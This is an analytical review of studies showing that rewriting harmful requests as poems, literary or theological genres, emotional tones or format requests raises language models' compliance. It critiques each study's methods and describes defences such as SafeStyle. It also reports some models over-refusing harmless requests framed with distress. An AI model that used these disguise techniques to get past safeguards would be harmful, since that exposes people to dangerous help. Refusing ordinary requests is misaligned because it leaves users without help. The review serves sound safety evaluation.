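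Five people also labelled a sample of 600 replies, producing 2,100 labels. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between these labels and the judges' but give no figure. In their introduction, they describe the sample as 5% of replies, although 600 out of 60,000 is 1%. The latest version of the paper still has the word "placeholder" where the names of two judges should be.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If verse had no effect, the judges would have had to mislabel about 38% of the safe replies to poems as unsafe, while making no such errors on prose. People reading 600 replies should have noticed that many errors. But for Anthropic's models, an error rate of about 3% would explain the whole gap.

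Bisconti and colleagues also compare verse with the jailbreak techniques that MLCommons applied to AILuminate requests, which raised compliance from 20% to 40%. They conclude that verse has the stronger effect but concede that the two evaluations are not directly comparable. Even for prose requests, the compliance rates in the two evaluations differ by 12 points, which shows how much a result can depend on the testing set-up.

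### Verse, metaphor or vocabulary

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that "stylistic variation alone" can defeat safety training. But they acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of figurative language, metre, unusual wording and narrative framing. Pierucci told DW in December 2025 that the team did not know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was responsible.

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, raises the same point as a criticism of the study. Queiroz argues that the study treats poetry as a single property and does not control for lexical complexity, so the difficulty or novelty of the text could explain the results. Queiroz suggests testing experimental prose, which can be just as strange as verse. If it worked equally well as a jailbreak, verse would not be essential to the effect.

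Each possible cause calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Verse form | The plain version against verse that keeps its literal wording |
| Metaphor that hides the request | Literal against figurative wording, in both prose and verse |
| Rarer or less alarming vocabulary | The plain version against literal prose that uses the poem's vocabulary |
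| An implied creative task | The plain version with and without a creative task attached |
| Rewriting of any kind | The plain version against an ordinary prose paraphrase by the same rewriter |

Bisconti's experiment can't show whether verse or metaphor caused more of the gap between literal prose, which scored 8%, and figurative verse, which scored 43%, because it didn't test figurative prose or literal verse. If figurative prose had scored 38% and literal verse 12%, metaphor would account for about 30 points of the gap and verse for about 4. If those two scores were swapped, verse would be the main cause.

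Metaphor can also make a poem so obscure that it is no longer the same request as the plain version. To check for this, a tester could show the poems to readers who have not seen the plain versions and ask them what the request is in each one. If the readers cannot tell, a model's answer is not clear evidence that it failed to recognise a harmful intention.

Testing the creative task separately would also help decide between the two explanations from 2023, because the competing-objectives account predicts that the task matters more than the verse.

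Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes in Qwen3-14B, which complied with 10.4% of the AILuminate requests in prose and 46.9% in verse. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed poetic devices from the poems, which had drawn unsafe replies, and added them to the prose, which the model had refused. On average, adding or removing a device changed about 16% of the safety labels. Removing rhyme made the replies to 5 of the 30 poems safe, and adding it made the replies to 7 of the prose requests unsafe.

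Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute all seven of those changes to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had meant replacing words that usually trigger a refusal. When they then moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the safety labels changed, but swapping in moderately neutral terms had no such effect. This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding about alarming words. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device is decisive and that odd style and altered vocabulary add up to produce compliance.

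The evidence about vocabulary is suggestive, but the figures for individual devices are hard to interpret. Because the test began with poems that had succeeded and prose that had failed, labels could only change in the expected direction. Small edits with no poetic purpose might also have changed some labels. Without such edits as a control, 5 changes out of 30 are weak evidence about the effect of rhyme.

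The same study examined the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. A simple classifier using these weights could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within either form it could tell safe replies from unsafe ones only about 66% of the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognises poetry and that its unsafe replies have another cause. However, punctuation was the classifier's strongest cue and the poems were 3.3 times as long as the prose, so the weights may reflect layout and length more than recognition of genre.

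Queiroz also objected that nobody had independently replicated the 2025 results. Both follow-ups come from the laboratory that produced those results, and both reuse AILuminate requests. One is Sorokoletova's, and the other, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), tests five literary and scholarly genres. The laboratory has withheld the original poems for security reasons. Outsiders can still test the general claim because the prose requests are public, but they have to produce their own poems.

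## The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark: five literary and scholarly genres

Icaro Lab followed its work on poetry with a wider test, the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai et al., April 2026), in which a model rewrites AILuminate requests in five literary and scholarly forms. Across 31 models, compliance was 3.84% for the plain versions and about 55% for the rewrites. This gap is wider than the one for poetry but harder to interpret, because each rewrite also gives the target model an analytical task.

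### How the rewrites work

DeepSeek V3.2 did the rewriting. The five families are a science-fiction tale, a passage of bureaucratic language, a fragmentary text that needs interpretation (hermeneutics), a scholastic debate in theological language, and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Strictly speaking, bureaucratic language is a register rather than a genre.

Galisai and colleagues then placed each rewrite inside its family's fixed instructions to analyse, translate or interpret the text. They chose tasks whose answers would contain much the same material as an answer to the plain request. They used unfamiliar language to exploit mismatched generalisation and the tasks to exploit competing objectives, the two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

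Each target model received only one message. Three open models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) labelled its reply safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. Human reviewers reviewed any reply that lacked a majority or was flagged as uncertain. Galisai and colleagues do not report how many such replies there were, but there may have been few, because three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority and their instructions offered no third label for doubtful cases.

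### Results by genre, provider and hazard

Compliance was lowest for the memoir, at 36.8%, and highest for the scholastic debate, at 64.7% (65.0% in the paper's abstract). If the replies were split equally among the five families, the other three averaged about 58%.

The paper gives the overall gap as 51.9 points in one passage and 51.3 in another. Both figures subtract the plain rate of 3.84%, the first from 55.75% and the second from 55.14%. The 31 published model rates average 55.75%, so that total evidently weights every model equally. The 55.14% total probably weights every reply equally, so models with fewer replies count for less. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

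Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The table gives the simple average for each provider's models on the rewrites, with the lowest and highest rates.

| Provider | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16.8% | 9.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 25.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| MiniMax | 29.2% | 29.2% (MiniMax M2.7) | Only one model |
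| OpenAI | 42.0% | 22.5% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 59.5% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Qwen | 42.0% | 29.3% (Qwen 3.5 27B) | 63.8% (Qwen 3 Max Thinking) |
| Meta | 62.6% | 61.5% (Llama 4 Scout) | 63.6% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| xAI | 65.7% | 54.2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 77.2% (Grok 4.20) |
| ByteDance | 67.0% | 62.5% (Seed 2.0 Lite) | 72.0% (Seed 2.0 Mini) |
| Mistral AI | 72.5% | 65.2% (Mistral Small) | 79.8% (Mistral Large) |
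| DeepSeek | 73.6% | 72.6% (DeepSeek R1) | 74.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| Z.ai | 73.8% | 72.3% (GLM 5.1) | 75.3% (GLM 5 Turbo) |
| Moonshot AI | 74.1% | 74.1% (Kimi K2.5) | Only one model |
| Google | 75.0% | 68.4% (Gemma 4 31B) | 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) |

The paper's list of models includes GPT-5.4 nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results.

As with poetry, compliance with plain requests did not reliably predict compliance with rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the compliance rate by 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models, 28.9 for MiniMax's and 72.5 for Moonshot's, which implies rates of roughly 2.7%, 0.3% and 1.6% for the plain requests. Anthropic's models therefore complied with more of the plain requests than the other two companies' models, but with far fewer of the rewrites.

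The provider averages depend heavily on which models Galisai and colleagues included. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini complied with 30% and 23% of the rewrites, while its two open models complied with 56% and 60%. A model's own score is therefore a better basis for choosing it than its provider's average.

Among the hazards, compliance on the rewrites was highest for advice about elections (69.0%), followed by non-violent crimes (66.2%), defamation (62.4%) and violent crimes (60.3%). It was among the lowest for child sexual exploitation, averaging a little over 40%, but ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 83.3% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

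Elections may rank first partly because of the scoring. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that AILuminate's rules allow a full answer to a request for electoral, legal, medical or financial advice if it carries a disclaimer. They left this category out of their own benchmark, reasoning that someone trying to defeat a model's safeguards will ignore a disclaimer. The judges' instructions in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* do not mention disclaimers, so the judges may have marked some advice unsafe that AILuminate's rules would allow.

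### How many requests each model answered

Galisai and colleagues report that the benchmark has 7,047 items. The public repository holds 3,600 prompts, according to PC Gamer's April 2026 interview with the researchers, *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build a bomb*. The number that each model answered differs from both figures, but can be estimated from the published percentages.

On indiscriminate weapons, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 8.9% (4 out of 45), GPT-5.4 scored 24.4% (11 out of 45) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 88.9% (40 out of 45). The other hazards have similar denominators, never much above 48, so most models seem to have answered about 690 rewrites in total. A few, including Gemma 4 31B, answered closer to 450.

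A rate near 50% from 690 replies has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small compared with the differences between most providers. With 45 replies, the margin is about 15 points, so many of the differences between two models on a single hazard could be due to chance. Both margins would be wider if several rewrites came from the same plain request. Galisai and colleagues do not report how many requests changed label in each direction, so readers cannot apply McNemar's test to the published results.

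### Genre and task change together

Galisai and colleagues call the gap a lack of "stylistic robustness" and conclude that refusals depend too much on a request's surface form. Their experiment cannot establish this because it compares only two of the four conditions needed.

| | No added task | With an analytical task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 3.84% | Not tested |
| New genre | Not tested | 55.14% |

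The gap of 51.3 points is the sum of three quantities: the effect of the task alone, the effect of the genre alone, and any extra effect of combining them. The experiment measures only the sum. If plain prose with the task scored 50%, the genre would hardly matter. If plain prose with the task and the new genre without the task each scored 10%, either change alone would add about 6 points, and combining them would add the other 39. A developer would need different remedies in these two cases, because training a model to refuse harmful requests in theological language would do little in the first.

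The task changes both how the request is presented and what the user asks the model to do, even if the answer contains the same dangerous material.

Other results suggest that the task contributes a good deal. When Latif and colleagues reran SORRY-Bench on recent commercial models, rewrites in the six writing styles raised compliance by an average of at most about 2 points. Maple and colleagues tested eleven kinds of attack and found that among the most effective were role-play and template attacks, which give the model a situation or a format to follow. Icaro Lab tested several models in both of its studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 0.6% of the automatic poems and 25.5% of the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark rewrites, gpt-oss-120b with 9% and 56%, and gpt-oss-20b with 23% and 60%. The added tasks could explain the increases, but the genres, the rewriter and two of the judges also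 changed.

The same problem affects comparisons between the five families, since each has its own task. The scholastic debate scored 28 points higher than the memoir, but this does not show that theological language is more effective than autobiography. The memoir's task is a psychological reading of a person, which may require fewer practical details.

The confound makes the gap harder to explain, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the gap exists. If the labels are right, many models that refused a plain request supplied the same kind of material when the request was part of a scholarly exercise, and developers need to fix that whichever element is responsible.

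### DeepSeek V3.2 as rewriter, judge and target

All three judges were also target models, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had written the rewrites. Each role could affect the results differently.

Including DeepSeek V3.2 as a target has little effect on the overall average, which is 55.75% for all 31 models, 55.1% without DeepSeek V3.2, and 54.4% without any of the three judges. DeepSeek V3.2 might process its own prose more easily than other models do, which would inflate its score, but its 74.5% is close to the rates for Google's and Z.ai's models, which had no part in building the benchmark.

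DeepSeek V3.2 is one of three judges, and its verdict stands only if another judge agrees. The judges see only the replies, so it cannot favour its own rewrites, but it could favour its own replies. A model that readily produces harmful material may also be less likely to recognise it. Both tendencies would make the measured gap too small.

The role of rewriter is the hardest to assess because, as with GPT-4's rewrites in SORRY-Bench, any habit of the rewriter affects every model's results. Using a second rewriter from another developer would show how large this effect is.

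Maple and colleagues normally exclude any model that helped to build or judge their tests. They later found one exception, a small Qwen model that had helped to generate one of the eleven attacks, and calculated how much this could affect its results. In the worst case, every reply to that attack was unsafe. Removing the attack would then lower the model's unsafe rate across all eleven, R, by (1 − R)/10, or 5 points if R is 50%. They cannot do this calculation for DeepSeek V3.2, the rewriter, because removing its rewrites would leave nothing to measure.

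### Judges who saw only the reply

The judges' instructions, which Galisai and colleagues print in full, contain the model's reply but neither the original request nor its rewrite. A judge can therefore decide only whether the reply looks dangerous on its own, not whether it answers the original request.

This could bias the gap in either direction. A judge who hasn't read the rewrite could miss harmful content that a reply describes using the rewrite's imagery. The judge could also mistake a technical-sounding description of an imaginary device in a story for real instructions.

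However, judges must label a reply unsafe when they are uncertain, which probably widens the gap. Several paragraphs of literary or theological analysis leave much more room for doubt than a short refusal of a plain request.

The definitions of the two labels add to the problem. Under the instructions, a safe reply must refuse, at least implicitly, and offer nothing usable, while an unsafe reply must contain harmful help. A harmless literary analysis fits neither definition because it neither refuses nor helps anyone do harm. A judge that followed the rule for doubtful cases would mark it unsafe. Such replies would be common after a request to analyse a text and rare after a plain request.

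Maple and colleagues give their judges the original request as context. They also compared automated labels with human ones and found that language models tend to mark safe replies as unsafe. Galisai and colleagues report no such comparison, and PC Gamer notes that they publish none of the replies labelled unsafe, so it is unclear how accurate or usable those replies were.

Judging errors alone probably don't explain the whole average gap. Even if the judges never missed an unsafe reply, they would have to mislabel more than half of the safe replies to rewrites as unsafe to produce it. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an error rate below 10% could produce its entire score of 9.2%. The large gaps for Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot are therefore much more reliable than the small ones for Anthropic's models.

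### What the rewrites may have changed

Galisai and colleagues tried to keep each request's harmful goal and hazard category fixed, but they don't report checking whether the rewrites did. In the poetry study, the laboratory had at least tested whether each poem stayed in the same category.

Rewrites that change the intent of a request could also widen or narrow the gap. An obscure rewrite can hide the request from the model, and a milder one gives the model less reason to refuse. SORRY-Bench's annotators could catch answers to a milder request because they compared every reply with the plain version of the request, but judges who see only the reply cannot.

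A rewriter may also add practical details that the plain request lacked. If a model repeats those details while analysing the text, its response could be labelled unsafe even though it adds nothing new, which would overstate the gap.

The plain versions come from AILuminate's public practice set, and co-author Matteo Prandi suggested to PC Gamer that developers may have trained their models on such public data. If so, 3.84% underestimates how often the models comply with direct requests in general, and part of the gap is due to this training. Testing new prose paraphrases of the same requests would show how large that part is.

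The study also has no benign counterparts to its prompts, so a low score such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's is as ambiguous as the low scores for poetry were. This doesn't change the measured gap, but it makes the ranking of the safest models less certain.

### A smaller gap from MLCommons

The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how much such results depend on the design. It also starts from AILuminate's practice prompts and compares each request with its disguised versions. Across eight open models and 264 requests, the unsafe rate rose about 7.6 points, from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger models was close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

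Several differences could explain why this gap is so much smaller than 51 points. Maple and colleagues used known kinds of attack, which developers may already have trained their models to resist, whereas the five humanities families were new or nearly so. Their plain rate is higher partly by design, because they kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a screening round. They also calibrated their judges against human labels. The two benchmarks differ too much to show which of these matters most, but clearly not every way of disguising a request produces a gap of 50 points.

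### The EU code of practice

Galisai and colleagues also interpret their results in light of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for such models. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google had signed the code's safety commitments by November 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* (2025).

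Galisai and colleagues conclude that probably no provider performs well enough to guarantee that it meets the EU's robustness requirements. The relevant chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, but it sets no maximum compliance rate. Each developer defines an acceptable level of risk and has to justify its judgement that the model stays within it. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting access. The chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, so some of the smaller models in the benchmark may fall outside it. A high score on the benchmark is therefore a reason to examine a developer's safeguards, but does not in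 itself show a breach.

The argument is stronger when it concerns how developers test their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring evaluations that use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and that match the capabilities of likely misusers. A developer that tested only direct requests would struggle to meet that standard, because a misuser can easily ask another model to disguise a request. This holds whether the genre or the task causes the gap.

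The results by type of risk are much less informative. The code lists four systemic risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Galisai and colleagues assign AILuminate's hazards to all of these except loss of control.

| Risk in the code | AILuminate hazards assigned to it | Compliance on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
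| CBRN | Indiscriminate weapons | 57.5% |
| Cyber offence | Intellectual property and privacy violations | 56.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | The other 12, including violent crime, self-harm, pornography and health advice | 54.7% |

Only the first assignment is close. Most copyright and privacy violations don't fit the code's category of cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. A request for pornography has little to do with harmful manipulation, which in the code means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

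Galisai and colleagues interpret the narrow spread between the three rates as a sign of "generalized governance failure". A simpler explanation is that two of the three groups are mixtures of unrelated hazards, whose averages would tend to fall near the overall average. In the abstract, they single out CBRN as the highest, but its one-point lead is based on about 1,400 replies across all the models and is well within the margin of error.

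Loss of control needs a different kind of test because it depends on a model's actions rather than the text of a single reply. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests it with multi-turn tasks for AI agents. MiniMax M2.7 failed all of its loss-of-control tasks, although the model had one of the lower rates on the humanities rewrites, at 29%.

### Newer models

Many of the models that Galisai and colleagues tested now have successors, but no one seems to have published results for the newer models on this benchmark. Prandi told PC Gamer that the team contacted the providers about the weaknesses, received no response, and then decided to release the data.

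Outsiders can run the test. Inspect Evals' *AHB* page, part of a UK government catalogue of AI evaluations, links to a fixed version of the code. Using the same version would let a tester compare new models on identical prompts. Developers can also train on the released rewrites, so a low score for a later model might show only that it has learned to refuse these five formats. Testers could check for this by pairing the same requests with genres and tasks that the benchmark does not include.

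*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence on successor models, though it tested different attacks. It found that fixed methods of obscuring a request succeeded in at most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies or changed the context succeeded more often.

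## Tone and formatting: adding style to plain requests and removing it from existing ones

The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* changed genre and task together, so we can't attribute its gap to style alone. Tone and formatting are smaller changes. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) added emotional tones, such as fear or flattery, to harmful requests from existing data sets. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) instead removed wording unrelated to the harm, such as a demand for a list, from benchmark requests. Both studies use HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but disagree about whether its requests are plain or, as Xiao and colleagues assume, already styled.

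### Eleven tones and sixteen models

Panda and Rai sampled 200 requests from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They put every request into 11 tones in two ways. For the templates, they inserted the original request word for word into a fixed frame for each tone. For the rewrites, GPT-4.1 reworded the whole request in each tone. Most of the 16 target models were open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge.

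The table gives compliance on HarmBench for seven of the models, with the average for all 16.

| Model | Plain | Templates | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 23.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 35.5% | 45.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.5% | 26.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% |
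| Average of all 16 | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% |

Compliance rose most in the study for Llama 3.2 3B, from 7.0% to 64.5%, which Panda and Rai report as a rise of 57 points. Their results on model size are mixed, although they call the weakness resistant to scaling. In the Qwen 2.5 family, compliance with the rewrites fell from 74.0% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest. Among the Llama models, the 3B and 70B versions both exceeded 60%, while the 8B version stayed below 20%.

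The results by tone look very different.

| Tone | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Polite | 4.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
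| Scolding | 2.6% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Plain version, average of 16 models | 4.9% | 32.1% | 10.4% |

No single tone had a success rate above 13.8% on any data set, yet the rewrites averaged 36.1% on HarmBench. This is probably because the figures by model count a request as successful if any of its 11 tones drew an unsafe reply. That would fit Panda and Rai's comment that the rises show "at least one linguistic style" getting past a model's safeguards. If so, the 57-point rise comes from comparing the best of 11 attempts with a single plain one. Wei and colleagues' result for 28 altered versions had the same limitation.

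Eleven attempts can produce a large rise even if tone has no effect. Suppose a model complies with 7% of requests on any one attempt, whatever the tone, and the attempts are independent. It would comply at least once in 11 attempts with 1 − 0.93¹¹, or 55%, of the requests. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 7%. A fair comparison would also give each plain request 11 attempts, using 11 neutral paraphrases.

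The rates by tone give a better estimate of the presentation gap. On HarmBench, the gap was about 3 points for the curious and fearful tones and 2 for the compassionate one. The other eight tones drew fewer unsafe replies than the plain versions did. An anxious or friendly manner may make a model slightly more compliant, while hostility seems to make it more careful.

The share of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe reply was 10.4% in the plain version and 13.8% in the curious tone, a small gap, but the outcome changed for about one request in seven. Panda and Rai report that 9.0% of requests drew an unsafe reply only in the curious tone, so the other 4.8% must have drawn one in both versions. That leaves 5.6% that drew one only in the plain version, which offset most of the 9.0%.

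These estimates assume that both tables cover the same requests and models in the same way, but the JailbreakHub results cast some doubt on that. The plain JailbreakHub requests averaged 32.1%, while every tone scored between 9.7% and 12.8%. Either any added emotion, including flattery, made the models refuse far more often, or the two tables use different denominators. Panda and Rai do not discuss the discrepancy.

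### Templates and rewrites

Models complied more often with rewrites than with templates in 39 of the 48 combinations of model and data set. If both figures count the best of 11 attempts, this comparison is fairer than comparing either with the plain versions. Panda and Rai suggest that rewrites work better because they resemble natural conversation, which makes them harder to distinguish from harmless requests. Another possibility is that rewriting slightly changed what was being requested.

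The question about the forgotten tablet shows the trade-off. A template for an anxious tone might produce "I keep worrying about this. I forgot this morning's tablet. Should I take it now or wait until tomorrow?" This keeps the original question, but the first sentence could precede any question. A rewrite might be "I'm scared I've harmed myself by missing a tablet. What do I do?" This sounds more like a worried person, but it drops the choice between now and tomorrow and adds a fear of injury, so a pharmacist would probably answer it differently.

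A template also keeps any alarming words in a harmful request, whereas a rewriter may replace them with milder ones. A model that complies with the rewritten request may be responding to the vocabulary rather than the emotion. However, each tone has only one template, so the result for that tone may depend on the template's exact wording. Many of the templates also put pressure on the model to answer, by pleading, praising it or threatening to switch to a competitor. That gives the model a reason to comply, as competing objectives would, so even the templates do not isolate tone.

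Panda and Rai instructed GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning of each request the same in every tone, but they report no separate check that it did. A few of their printed examples suggest that it sometimes did not. One soft-toned example turns the request into a hypothetical question. In the passive-aggressive example, the user predicts that the model will refuse and doesn't ask it for anything, and in the scolding one, the user asks why it has not answered already. A model could reply literally to either of the last two without providing anything harmful, which may partly explain why those two tones scored so low.

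Humans checked the judge, GPT-4.1, only on replies to plain requests, so the check does not show how accurately it labels replies to emotional ones.

Panda and Rai also tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 restates each styled request in a neutral tone before the target model sees it. On HarmBench, this reduced average compliance with the styled requests from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the plain rate of 10.4%. They consider this causal evidence that much of the effect comes from style rather than from paraphrasing in general. The JailbreakHub results do not fit that explanation. Removing only the added tone should have returned compliance to the plain rate of 32.1%, but the neutral restatements averaged 5.7%. The restatement probably removed more than tone, and it may have done so on HarmBench too.

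### Distress without an appeal

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, used a cleaner design to study one emotion, and they included harmless requests. They placed a short statement of distress before each request and left the request unchanged. For comparison, they placed a matching statement of calm before the same request, so both versions opened with a sentence of similar form. The openings describe only the user's state of mind and do not plead with the model or praise it.

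They also checked the manipulation before collecting any replies. A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, neither found a change in what the user asked for.

Miao and colleagues tested two small open models on 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless, unanswered: calm | Harmless, unanswered: distressed | Harmful, fulfilled: calm | Harmful, fulfilled: distressed |
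|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 22.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |

Distress therefore made Qwen less helpful but not noticeably less safe. The rise for Llama was three requests and could easily be chance. Even for Qwen, the size of the effect depends on the scoring, because a separate labelling of its replies to the distressed requests counted 14% as unanswered rather than 22.9%.

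Miao and colleagues then had Qwen3 8B work the distress into the harmless requests, the same step as moving from a template to a rewrite. By the separate labelling, the share of requests left unanswered rose from 14% to 31% for Qwen and from 23% to 33% for Llama. Outright refusals became rarer, but many more replies offered sympathy and ignored the question. Perhaps the distress interfered more with answering when it was part of the request, or perhaps the rewriting made the question less clear. They describe checking that the emotion was part of the request, but they don't describe a new check of the request's meaning.

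These results are compatible with the small gap Panda and Rai reported for the fearful tone, because the models, requests and wording all differ. They also show why a study of tone needs benign counterparts to its harmful requests, since Qwen would seem unaffected by distress if judged on the harmful ones alone.

### Style already present in benchmark requests

Xiao and colleagues observe that many benchmark requests combine a harmful aim with an instruction about the form of the answer. In a harmless request such as "create a list of healthy snacks", the aim is "healthy snacks", and they call the rest a style pattern. They define inflation as the compliance rate for the full request minus the rate for the aim alone.

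Xiao and colleagues collected requests from seven benchmarks, including HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench, and asked GPT-4o to extract the aim of each using only words from the original. They checked the results with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They then dropped the 4% of requests from which GPT-4o could remove nothing and inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand. They tested the final 2,134 pairs on 36 models from seven families.

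Compliance was higher for the full requests in 32 of the 36 models. A paired test across the models gave a p-value of 0.0002, although models from the same family are not fully independent. The Mistral models had the most inflation, while the Gemma and Llama models had little or showed the reverse. Results were similar with two other judges. Inflation was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

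The main weakness of this measure is that a bare aim is not quite a request. Someone who types only "healthy snacks" might want a list, a recipe or a definition, and a model might ask which. With a harmful aim, the same uncertainty could lower compliance even if the model is no better at recognizing the danger. The extraction also removes more than formatting. In the examples Xiao and colleagues print, it sometimes drops a demand for detailed instructions or a condition on how the user wants to carry out the task. The entailment check may not catch such losses, because a specific statement implies a less specific one, as "I missed my morning tablet" implies "I missed a tablet".

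A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems by adding known styles instead of removing existing ones. Xiao and colleagues combined 50 harmful aims with six requests for a particular form of answer and compared each combination with the aim alone.

| Form of answer requested | Average change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
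| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

Asking for a list, their standard example of a style pattern, had almost no effect on average. Asking for Shakespearean English raised compliance in 31 of the 36 models, but asking for a legal document did so in only 16. The result for poems is not comparable with Icaro Lab's 35-point gap, because here the request is in prose and only the answer should be a poem. Asking for any of these forms also sets a writing task, so the experiment does not fully separate style from task either.

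### Attention to style

To find out why some models had more inflation than others, Xiao and colleagues examined attention weights in the 35 open models. For each request, they subtracted the average attention on the words stating the harmful aim from the average attention on the style pattern. Models that gave relatively more attention to style tended to have more inflation. The rank correlation was 0.456, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

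This association is moderate and may partly reflect differences between model families. Mistral models ranked high on both measures and Gemma models ranked low on attention to style, but families also differ in many other ways, including their safety training. The correlation disappeared in two of the seven benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

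The developers of the OLMo models have published the instructions they used for training, so Xiao and colleagues could search them for the style patterns in the benchmarks. Patterns that raised compliance shared more two-word sequences with the training instructions than patterns that did not. A model may have learned from thousands of harmless examples to fulfil requests in a familiar form. This finding about overlap is only a correlation, but it suggested an experiment.

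### Training a model on one style

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the same 1,000 harmless instructions, with answers from GPT-4o. Some versions asked for a list, some asked for a poem, one kept the original mixture of styles, and one had the style removed. The researchers filtered out answers with safety-related content, so the training included no harmful requests or refusals. They then tested each resulting model on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

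Fine-tuning on any version raised compliance with harmful requests, as earlier research had found for harmless data in general. The rise was sharpest when the test style matched the training style. A model trained on poems became more likely to fulfil harmful requests for poems, and the same was true of lists. Replacing half of the training set with style-free instructions greatly reduced the effect, and training on the original mixture produced the smallest overall rise. News stories and legal documents showed the same pattern as lists and poems.

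Xiao and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned to comply after certain opening words. They rephrased the request for a list so that it shared no opening with the training instructions, and compliance still rose significantly. It rose much less when the opening word matched but the style did not. The models seem to have learned something about requests for lists rather than about a particular phrase.

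This experiment gives stronger evidence about causes than the correlations do, because the models began identical and differed only in their training data. The result also fits mismatched generalisation, but here the imbalance between ordinary training and safety training grew because harmless training in one style increased while safety training stayed the same. A style can therefore become risky by being common in ordinary training, as well as by being rare in safety training. The experiment does not show that the same process produced the gaps in commercial models, whose training data is private.

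### SafeStyle

If the imbalance is the cause, adding refusals in the same style should correct it. Xiao and colleagues call this remedy SafeStyle. They add 50 safety examples, each a harmful request paired with a refusal, to 10,000 harmless instructions, and match the style of the examples to that of the instructions.

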